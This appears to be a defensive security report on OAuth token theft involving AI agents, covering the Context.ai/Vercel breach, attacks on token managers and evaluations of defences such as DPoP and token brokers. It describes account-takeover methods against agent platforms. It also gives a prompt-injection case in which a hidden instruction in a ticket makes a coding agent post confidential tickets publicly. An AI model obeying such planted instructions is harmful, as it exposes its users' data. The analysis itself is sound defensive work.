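The number of organisations that lost data is unclear. Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations", but its own report gives no number. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). That count leaves out any affected company that hadn't made an announcement, while Google's figure may include companies that lost no data.

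### An employee chooses "Allow All"

Salesloft's customers had chosen to use Drift, but in the next case, the AI company that lost the tokens had no contract with the company the attacker broke into.

In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a service whose AI agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, signed up with a work Google account. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the employee granted "Allow All" permissions.

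In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in the Amazon cloud environment that ran the service. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. In April, partly through information from Vercel, it learned that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. The intruder appeared to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

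Shutting down the servers stopped further thefts from them but didn't cancel the tokens already taken. Neither company says when the intruder first used the Vercel employee's token, so it's unclear whether revoking every user's token in March would have prevented the break-in at Vercel.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached an internal environment and decrypted some customers' environment variables. Customers use these variables to store values their applications need, such as API keys, database passwords and signing keys.

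Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading it once it was saved. Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had obtained any sensitive variables. Someone with enough internal access could read the others, although Penligent's *Vercel Security Incident* (2026) notes that Vercel's documentation describes all variables as encrypted on disk. Vercel has since made new variables sensitive by default.

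One employee's consent exposed the secrets of companies that may never have heard of Context.ai. Vercel first notified what it called a limited subset of customers and later found a few more compromised accounts, but it has not published a total. It also found some compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to this incident. Vercel closed the case on 16 October 2026.

Vercel warned that the breach of Context.ai's application could affect hundreds of users across many organisations. Context.ai didn't say how many users' tokens the intruder took. The two companies name only one organisation, Vercel, where someone used a stolen token.

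### Where the two companies' accounts differ

Vercel's bulletin begins with the compromise of Context.ai and doesn't discuss Vercel's own settings for outside applications. Context.ai says those settings appear to have let a Vercel employee grant broad access to the company's Google Workspace.

Both companies could have limited the damage. Penligent explains that Google lets a company's administrators trust an outside application, restrict it to certain data or block it. Vercel could therefore have stopped its employee from granting access. Context.ai chose which permissions to request. According to Penligent's account of Context.ai's statement, the employee allowed all of them, so a shorter list would have made "Allow All" less dangerous.

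The companies also describe the attacker's access differently. Context.ai writes that the attacker used a token to access Vercel's Google Workspace, while Vercel writes that the attacker took over the employee's account. An OAuth token doesn't normally let its holder sign in to Google as the user, and how the attacker got from the token to the employee's Vercel account remains unexplained. A thief who can read someone's email could look for password-reset messages or sign-in links from other services, but neither company says this happened.

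Context.ai also hasn't said how the intruder entered its cloud environment. The Hacker News (2026) reports a possible explanation from the security company Hudson Rock. In February 2026, an infostealer called Lumma infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. The malware took the employee's Google Workspace credentials and logins for several services that Context.ai used. The timing fits, but nobody has confirmed that the intruder used these credentials.

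Another security company, OX Security, traces the start of the attack to Context.ai's browser extension, which it says the Vercel employee installed and signed in to with a work account. The extension, which Google removed from its store on 27 March, included a separate OAuth permission to read files in Google Drive. Neither Vercel nor Context.ai mentions the extension in its statement, so the stolen token could have come from either the extension or the Office Suite.

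Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters offered to sell the stolen data for $2 million. Austin Larsen, one of the Google analysts who reported the Drift theft, thought the seller was probably an impostor.

### Token managers shared by many agents

Context.ai's agents reached users' other applications through another company's service, which Context.ai doesn't name. Such arrangements are common because storing and renewing tokens correctly is difficult. An agent's developer can pay a specialist to run a token manager, a service that handles sign-ins and keeps the tokens, instead of doing this work for every tool. Users may not know this company exists.

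In *Back to the Future*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Luo, Wang and colleagues call this arrangement "OAuth-as-a-Service". The token manager creates a record, called a connection, for each combination of user, agent and tool, and stores the token in it. The agent keeps only the connection's ID, which isn't secret, and an API key that identifies the agent to the token manager.

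The OAuth standard doesn't cover this division of work, so each company designed its own version. The researchers examined seven products, two of them from Microsoft, and found 16 cases in which an attacker could take over a user's account at a connected tool.

| What the token manager failed to do | Vulnerable cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the same person started and finished the sign-in | 5 | Ask the agent who is signed in before accepting the token |
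| Restrict where the browser goes after the sign-in | 2 | Accept only an exact address registered in advance |
| Tell the service which agent the user was approving | 3 | Give each agent its own client ID |
| Keep the sign-ins of different agents and tools apart | 6 | Give each tool of each agent its own redirect address |

In the first kind of attack, called session fixation, the attacker is an ordinary user of the same agent as the victim. The attacker asks the agent to connect to a file-storage service such as Dropbox, receives a sign-in link and sends it to the victim. The link leads to the service's real site. If the victim approves the request, the token manager stores the victim's token in the attacker's connection, and the attacker can use the agent to read the victim's files.

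An agent that handles its own sign-ins can prevent this by checking that the browser returning from a sign-in belongs to the user who started it. A token manager can't check who is signed in to the agent, so it has to send the browser on to the agent, which reports the user's identity. This doesn't work well for an agent inside a messaging app such as Slack, because a browser can open the app but can't easily return the user to the right conversation. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, instead has users copy a PIN into the chat.

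That extra step can create a new weakness. Two of Microsoft's services let an attacker influence where the browser went next and so collect the victim's authorization code. The researchers showed that an attacker could use one of these flaws to steal email from Outlook. Microsoft fixed both flaws.

Other flaws let one developer's agent attack users of another developer's agent. Many token managers offer ready-made connections to popular tools and use the same client ID for every agent. The tool may then skip the consent page for a malicious agent because the user has already approved a legitimate one, as can happen with MCP servers that share a client ID. The attacker only needs to register as a developer with the token manager.

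The most common flaw allows a version of the mix-up attack on MCP sign-ins. The attacker registers an agent with a tool of their own, and the token manager sends that tool a code from a legitimate service. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on Copilot Studio, using an attacker's agent and a company's agent that only its staff could sign in to. After the victim clicked once, the attacker could sign in to the company's agent as the victim and use whatever data and tools it gave that person.

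By the time of the talk, vendors had fixed 8 of the 16 cases and were working on another. The research shows that these attacks work on real products, but it doesn't report that criminals had used them. It also can't show how common the flaws are across all token managers, since it covered only seven products.

Arcade changed a proposal for the Model Context Protocol after the researchers contacted it, and now describes a check that the same user starts and finishes each sign-in. It also requests separate permissions for each tool, which limits what a stolen token can do. An intruder who took over its token store could still take many customers' tokens, and Arcade acknowledges that its control plane isn't invincible. It suggests that customers run the software on their own servers. This keeps their tokens apart from other companies' tokens, but each customer must then protect its own store.

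### One build machine at Smithery

Customers can also lose tokens when a hosting company doesn't properly separate one customer's servers from another's. Smithery builds and hosts MCP servers from code that developers submit. In October 2025 GitGuardian described a flaw in the build process. Developers could specify which folder to build from, and Smithery didn't check that the folder was inside their own project.

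GitGuardian's researchers read files from Smithery's build machine by specifying a folder outside the project. One file contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company where Smithery ran its customers' servers. The token had far more permissions than the build needed and gave control of more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers.

An attacker with that token could have run code on other customers' servers and read the credentials that agents sent to them. Many of those credentials would probably have been API keys, which many MCP servers rely on. The attack would not have required malware on users' computers or a mistake in the server developers' code. Smithery fixed the flaw in June 2025, within days of GitGuardian's report, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone else had exploited it.

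### Using a stored token without copying it

A token manager can give the agent the token for each request, or it can add the token itself and forward the request to the tool (Luo and colleagues describe both designs). If the manager forwards requests, an intruder who takes over the agent's server may find no OAuth tokens there.

An intruder may not need to copy the tokens. The token manager identifies the agent by its API key, so someone who steals that key and the connection IDs could presumably send requests in the agent's name for all its users, and the manager would attach the right token to each request. Until the developer replaces the API key, the thief can do much the same damage as with copied tokens. Replacing that one key stops the thief without revoking every user's tokens.

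A thief who steals one user's sign-in to an agent can use that user's stored tokens in a similar way. Claude users can connect their email and file storage so that Claude can search them. In 2026, infostealers took session cookies from Claude users, and those cookies reportedly gave access to the connected services too. A thief with such a cookie can ask Claude to find a contract in the owner's email, and Claude's servers fetch it with the stored token, which the thief never sees.

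Reading email this way could be harder to notice than the heavy usage Anthropic warned about. The request reaches the email provider from an application the user approved, with a genuine token, so an administrator who checks the provider's logs might see nothing unusual. Claude's conversation history could show the activity more clearly, unless the thief deletes the conversation.

An administrator who revokes Claude's access at the email provider stops the thief from reading email through Claude, but the thief can still use the Claude account and anything else connected to it. To shut the thief out completely, the owner has to end the stolen Claude session.

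## Tests of defences against stolen tokens

Some of the defences below make a stolen token useless to the thief, and others keep the agent from holding a token at all. None depends on the model noticing an attack, which is unusual. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies of coding agents and found that most defences rely on the model's judgement and deal with one threat at a time.

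Few tests have been published. Two of the defences below, a token vault and a filter for transcripts, have been tested on agent software, each by its own developers. The evidence for the rest comes mostly from how the standards work and how the thefts happened.

### Short lifetimes

If someone finds a one-hour access token in a day-old log, the tracker will reject it because it has expired. If the log also contains a 30-day refresh token that is still in use, they can exchange it for new access tokens for another 29 days. Google's logging plugin could leave both kinds of token in the same database.

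An agent that runs around the clock with one-hour tokens uses about 720 of them in a month. If someone copied a month's log, only the latest one or two tokens would still work.

The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't specify a lifetime. Arcade gives 15 minutes as an example. An agent with 15-minute tokens has to renew them 96 times a day, so it needs constant access to a refresh token. Shorter lifetimes for access tokens therefore make the refresh token more valuable to steal than the access token.

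They also do little against a thief who is already inside, as the theft of TanStack's publishing token showed.

A service can refuse to issue refresh tokens, and the IETF guidance tells services to decide for each client based on the risk. Without a refresh token, the developer has to sign in again every time the access token expires, so the agent can't work overnight unattended. The decision is harder when agents register themselves. Model Context Protocol warns that a malicious program could register and claim to need refresh tokens, and suggests that services restrict these tokens to known domains.

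The IETF also recommends that refresh tokens expire after going unused for some time. This disables a copy in a forgotten backup, but it doesn't stop a thief who keeps renewing the token, because each renewal counts as use.

### When thief and owner present the same refresh token

Under rotation, a service that receives a retired refresh token cancels the current one from the same sign-in.

Suppose the developer signs in at 9:00 to a service with one-hour access tokens, and a thief copies the refresh token at 9:30. If the agent renews first, at 10:00, the thief's copy is out of date. When the thief tries it at 10:20, the service refuses it and cancels the agent's new refresh token. The agent can usually continue until its access token expires at 11:00, and then the developer has to sign in again. (A 30-minute grace period like Linear's could let the thief's attempt succeed.)

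If the thief renews first, at 9:40, the thief gets a working access token and refresh token. At 10:00 the agent presents the old refresh token, and the service cancels the thief's new refresh token. By then the thief has had access for 20 minutes, and may keep it until 10:40, because cancelling a refresh token doesn't always cancel access tokens already issued.

In both cases the developer sees only a request to sign in again, and may not suspect a theft unless the service reports the reuse. If malware is still on the computer, it can copy the new token too.

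Rotation misses a thief who uses only access tokens and never renews them. It can also miss a thief who renews them if the developer reinstalls the agent and signs in again. The agent then gets a new series of tokens and stops using the old ones, so the thief can continue the old series without a conflict unless someone revokes it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires refresh token rotation for public clients, such as an agent on a laptop. Oracle's Access Manager, a sign-in product for companies, cancels all the refresh tokens it has issued when it detects reuse. Neither the MCP rules nor the IETF guidance requires rotation for confidential clients, such as a vendor's servers, because these must prove their identity at each renewal. An intruder who steals both the vendor's client secret and its refresh tokens may therefore face no reuse detection.

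### DPoP: a token that needs a key

Rotation detects some thefts after they happen, but a sender-constrained token is meant to fail as soon as a thief tries to use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), an internet standard, defines the main method for this.

The agent first creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can share. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature made with the private key, but nobody can work out the private key from the public one. When the agent exchanges its authorization code for tokens, it attaches a short signed message, called a proof, that includes the public key. The authorization server then issues an access token tied to that key. If the agent runs on a laptop, the server also ties the refresh token to the key.

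Each later request carries the access token and a new proof. The proof contains:

- the type of request and the web address it goes to
- the time and a unique ID
- a hash of the access token

The tracker checks that the signature matches the public key in the proof and that the token belongs to that key. It also checks that the address, request type and hash agree with the request, and that the proof is recent. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

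Someone who copies the token from a log doesn't have the private key. They can sign a proof with their own key, but the tracker will detect that the token belongs to a different one.

A log that records every header would contain the agent's old proofs as well. Each proof works for only one address and type of request, and services should accept it for no more than seconds or minutes. A service can also store the IDs of recent proofs and reject any that are reused. Fett and colleagues admit that this isn't always feasible, for example when several servers handle requests but don't share their records.

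The remaining gap may matter more for MCP than for other uses. A proof doesn't cover the body of the request, and an agent normally sends all its tool calls for one MCP server to the same address. If the server doesn't check for repeated IDs, someone who copies a fresh proof could attach it to a different tool call.

DPoP should also stop a proxy like the one Mitiga placed between Claude Code and Atlassian, if both supported it. Claude Code would sign a proof for the proxy's address, and Atlassian would reject the proof because the address isn't its own. But Mitiga's package was already running on the developer's computer, where it could have tried other methods.

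### Why malware can still get a signature

Even if a security chip holds the private key, malware on the same computer may be able to get the agent's program or the chip to sign a proof. The signature is genuine, so the service accepts it. The malware can then make the request itself or pass the token and the proof to the attacker, who uses them from elsewhere. Fett and colleagues write that DPoP's security "is no longer guaranteed" if an attacker can run code inside the client.

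The defence still limits the attacker, because each request needs a new signature from the victim's computer. Malware could get around this by preparing proofs in advance with future timestamps. A service can prevent that by requiring each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose.

Even without this value, the damage is limited. Each proof used with an access token contains a hash of that token, so nobody can prepare one for a token that doesn't exist yet. The attacker could use a prepared proof to get a new access token but couldn't then use that token. If access tokens last an hour, the prepared proofs stop being useful within an hour of the malware's removal. Fett and colleagues therefore advise services that don't require such a value to make access tokens short-lived.

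### Other ways to tie access to a device

Mutual TLS ties a token to a key through the encrypted connection. Normally, only the server proves its identity when a connection opens. With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The service then accepts the token only from a client with that certificate. This protects the whole request, including the body, better than DPoP does. But certificates are awkward for people to manage in a browser, which is one reason DPoP was developed.

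Device-bound browser sessions apply a similar idea to cookies. The browser keeps a private key on the device. To renew a short-lived cookie, the browser must prove that it has this key. With such a session, a stolen Claude cookie could stop working soon after the theft.

### Who supports DPoP now

Most agents that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can't rely on DPoP yet. MCP's July 2026 rules require agents to send access tokens with the label `Bearer`, but DPoP tokens use the label `DPoP`. DPoP support therefore has to come from an optional extension, which the MCP project hasn't finished.

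Completing the extension and getting products to adopt it are listed as future work on Model Context Protocol's roadmap. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, dates the roadmap to 22 August 2026 in *MCP's 2026 roadmap makes enterprise readiness a top priority* (2026). A fuller version of the roadmap assigns this work to a working group that was still forming, and describes existing servers as relying on "pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". The project's directory marks an earlier group on DPoP as completed, which apparently means that the group finished its work, not that the extension is ready.

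Some services outside MCP have gone further in adopting DPoP or mutual TLS. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) reports that the social network Bluesky requires DPoP and that FAPI 2.0, a set of security rules used in banking, accepts it. Oracle's Access Manager supports mutual TLS, but Linear's access tokens are ordinary bearer tokens. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many major services support either method.

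A service could protect its refresh tokens before MCP servers change anything. The DPoP standard lets an authorization server tie only the refresh token to the agent's key and issue ordinary access tokens. A thief could use a copied access token until it expired but couldn't renew it without the key.

A server that doesn't support DPoP would probably accept a DPoP access token as an ordinary bearer token, without requiring a proof, so issuing DPoP tokens for use with that server gives less protection than it seems to.

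### A vault that adds the token to each request

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested the company's own token broker, Corvic Security Vault. A token broker adds the token to requests so that the agent never has a copy.

For each outside service, the vault stores a record called a connector. It contains the service's web address, the credential and the header used to send it. The agent's code gets only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to the connector's address, the vault adds the credential outside the code's process.

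The researchers ran two experiments in the sandbox where the agent's code normally runs, one with a connector for GitHub and the other with a connector for FRED, an economic data service. They set the expected result of each check in advance, and all 16 checks gave that result.

A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code contained no credential, so the vault must have added one. The researchers then looked for places where the credential might have leaked:

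- None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained anything that looked like a credential.
- None of 12 files where programs often keep credentials existed.
- Three websites that send back whatever they receive returned no credential.
- OpenAI's service refused a request because it had no credential, so the vault hadn't sent it the one for GitHub.
- The internal addresses that supply cloud credentials didn't answer within six seconds.

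The FRED connector failed because the vault sent the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues report this as a configuration error that leaked nothing, but it also weakens part of their evidence. They reason that a search for leaks means little without a successful request to show that the vault was supplying a credential. Only the GitHub experiment had a successful request, but the searches of the 12 files and the cloud addresses were part of the FRED experiment.

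The tests also provide little evidence about OAuth in particular. The researchers don't specify whether the GitHub credential was an OAuth token, and they didn't test whether code in the sandbox could capture a token during renewal. They didn't test redirects or an approved service controlled by an attacker either. If an approved service repeats the request in an error message, as Meta Ads MCP did, the token could return to the agent and enter the model's context.

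### What a broker can't stop

Suppose a hidden instruction in a ticket tells the coding agent to collect confidential tickets and post them in a public comment. The agent asks the broker to send one request to read the tickets and another to post the comment. Both go to the tracker's approved address, so the broker adds the token to each. The attacker gets the confidential tickets without obtaining the token.

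Kenney and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack, but they estimated how much the vault would help. They scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum score of 25. With the vault, the score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a chat and from 25 to 12 for prompt injection. It fell only from 20 to 15 for a connector with too many permissions, because the vault doesn't change what the token allows. These scores are the developers' judgements of their own product, not measurements, though the order of the reductions is plausible.

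To limit misuse, the broker or another program outside the model has to check what each request does. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the type of request, the address, the amount of data and the user's own permissions. They would also require a person to approve deletions, publication and large exports. These checks can stop an unusual request, but a harmful request may look like normal work.

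A broker can also run on the same machine as the agent. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research on credentials used by programs, describes a product from Riptides that gives the agent a substitute token. The kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, replaces the substitute with the real token as the request leaves the machine. A thief who copies the substitute can't use it with the outside service. An attacker with administrator rights might still be able to reach the real token. NHI Mgmt Group doesn't report a test of the product.

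The real tokens also have to be stored somewhere. Ganesan points out that the secrets in a vault are still bearer tokens, so an intruder who steals them can use them elsewhere, as the attacker did with Drift's.

### Filtering what gets saved

Even when an agent holds a token, its software can avoid saving extra copies in logs and transcripts. In October 2026, Khan and Kumar K S tested a program that shortens a coding agent's transcripts into a "ledger" of what the agent did, such as which files it changed and whether each change succeeded.

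Before saving the data, the program keeps only the fields on an approved list, which leaves out prompts, messages, command text and tool output. The design then calls for replacing anything in the remaining text that looks like a credential. The program also replaces file paths with hashes.

The researchers found credential-like strings in 1,326 records in the original transcripts but none in the ledger. The ledger took up 15.2 MB, compared with 76.1 MB for the transcripts. Reading and filtering about five months of work took 2.34 seconds on a laptop, so this step adds little delay.

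The result provides little evidence of how well a filter can recognise a token, because the ledger contains none of the conversation's text and so leaves out any token in it, whatever the token's format. The search for leftover credentials also used the same few patterns as the search of the transcripts, so it could have missed an OAuth token in another format.

The program only reads the transcripts, so they stay on the disk with their secrets, where an infostealer can still take them. A user couldn't resume a conversation from the ledger alone. The ledger would reduce the risk mainly for a developer who shares it with colleagues instead of the transcript, or who deletes the old transcripts.

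A filter that keeps most of the text is harder to get right, because it has to recognise each secret. The tj-actions attacker got secrets past GitHub's log filter by encoding them. Removing whole log fields known to hold secrets is safer. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorization headers, cookies and secrets in web addresses, while keeping the connector's name and an ID for tracing a request. These fields have to be removed before the first copy of the log is saved, because deleting a token later doesn't remove it from backups.

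### The Agent Authenticator, an unbuilt design

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, combines several of these defences. No full version exists, so nobody has measured how well it works.

Ganesan's design builds on passkeys, which let people sign in with a private key on their device instead of a password. A person usually has to confirm each sign-in with a fingerprint or a PIN, which an agent working alone can't do. The developer instead uses a passkey once to sign a mandate that specifies which services the agent may use, what it may do there and until when.

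A separate program keeps a different private key for each service, in a security chip where possible, and signs a request only if the mandate allows it. The service then issues a short-lived access token, which DPoP makes usable only with the agent's key. If the mandate marks an action as risky, the program sends a description of it to the developer's phone, and the developer's approval covers only that action.

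The software that runs the agent, not the model, tells the signing program which service the agent is connected to. A hidden instruction could still make the agent contact an attacker's server, but the agent would have no key for that server. The instruction could also make the agent misuse a service that the mandate allows.

Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked the s1ngularity attack on Nx users, because the malware would have found no credentials on the disk. That would be true only of services that had adopted the design. The malware could still have taken an old API key from a `.env` file.

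The design falls back on a token broker for services that support none of the necessary standards. It also depends on users reading the approval requests carefully. Ganesan concedes that frequent requests may tire people and that this needs testing with users.

### Narrow scopes and revocation

However it leaks, a token that can only file tickets is less useful to a thief than one that can also export the whole tracker. The MCP rules recommend that a server specify which scopes a request needs, and that the agent ask for only those. If the server doesn't specify any, the agent asks for every scope on the server's published list, so a long list leads to tokens with broad access.

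When the agent later needs another permission, it asks the user to approve a new token. The rules recommend that it also request its earlier scopes again, so that it doesn't lose them. Its access can grow with each new task, and a thief who copies the token after three months may be able to do much more than one who copied it in the first week. Signing in again with a short list of scopes would reverse this, but the user has to think of it.

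Scopes also can't be narrower than the service allows, as with the `read` scope that Linear adds to every token.

Revocation works against every kind of leak, but only if someone does it. LiteLLM's staff planned to revoke their exposed master key but never did. In Ganesan's design, revoking the agent's access in the company's central sign-in system also destroys the matching keys.

Some services check access tokens without contacting the authorization server, so they may accept a token after someone has revoked its access. Shorter token lifetimes limit how long a thief can keep using a stolen token after that, to at most an hour for one-hour tokens compared with up to a day for 24-hour tokens.

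### Routes and defences compared

In the table, "prevented" means the thief gets no usable token, "limited" means the defence reduces the risk or the damage, and "unaffected" means it makes little or no difference. The ratings are for a setup in which the service supports DPoP, nobody can copy the agent's private key from its device, and the broker runs on a separate machine. Most combinations have no published test, so the ratings are based on how each defence works. Narrow scopes and revocation have no column because they can limit the damage in every row.

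| Route | Short access-token lifetimes | Refresh-token rotation | DPoP | Token broker | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An infostealer or malicious package copies a token file | Limited: access tokens expire, but the thief can use the refresh token | Limited: the service notices if both thief and agent renew | Limited: the copy fails elsewhere, but malware can request signatures | Limited: the file has no service token, but may hold the agent's login to the broker | Unaffected: the agent needs the token in its file |
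| Someone reads a log or error message | Limited: old access tokens fail, but fresh ones work | Limited: a logged refresh token stops working once the agent renews | Prevented: the reader has no private key, if the service refuses repeated proofs | Limited: the agent's log has no token, but the broker's log may | Limited: the filter may miss unfamiliar or encoded tokens |
| A script prints the token into the model's context | Limited: access tokens in old transcripts fail | Limited: refresh tokens in old transcripts have usually been replaced | Prevented: the transcript has no private key | Prevented: the script never receives the token, unless the service returns it | Limited: the filter may miss the token or run too late |
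| Malicious code reads memory or environment variables | Limited: the thief has to act before the token expires | Limited: the service notices only if both thief and agent renew | Limited: the key stays on the device, but malware can request signatures | Limited: the thief gets no service token, but may use the agent's login to the broker | Unaffected: the program needs the token to work |
| A hostile server receives the agent's token | Unaffected: the agent keeps sending new tokens | Unaffected: the agent doesn't send refresh tokens to the server | Limited: the server can't reuse the agent's token, but still controls any upstream token | Limited: the broker refuses unapproved addresses, but an approved server can turn hostile | Unaffected: the agent has to send a working token |
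| An intruder enters a service that stores tokens | Unaffected: the intruder can use the refresh tokens to get new access tokens | Limited: it detects reuse only if the service rotates tokens for confidential clients | Limited: it helps only if the intruder can't copy or use the service's keys | Unaffected: the broker is itself such a service | Unaffected: the service needs the stored tokens to work |
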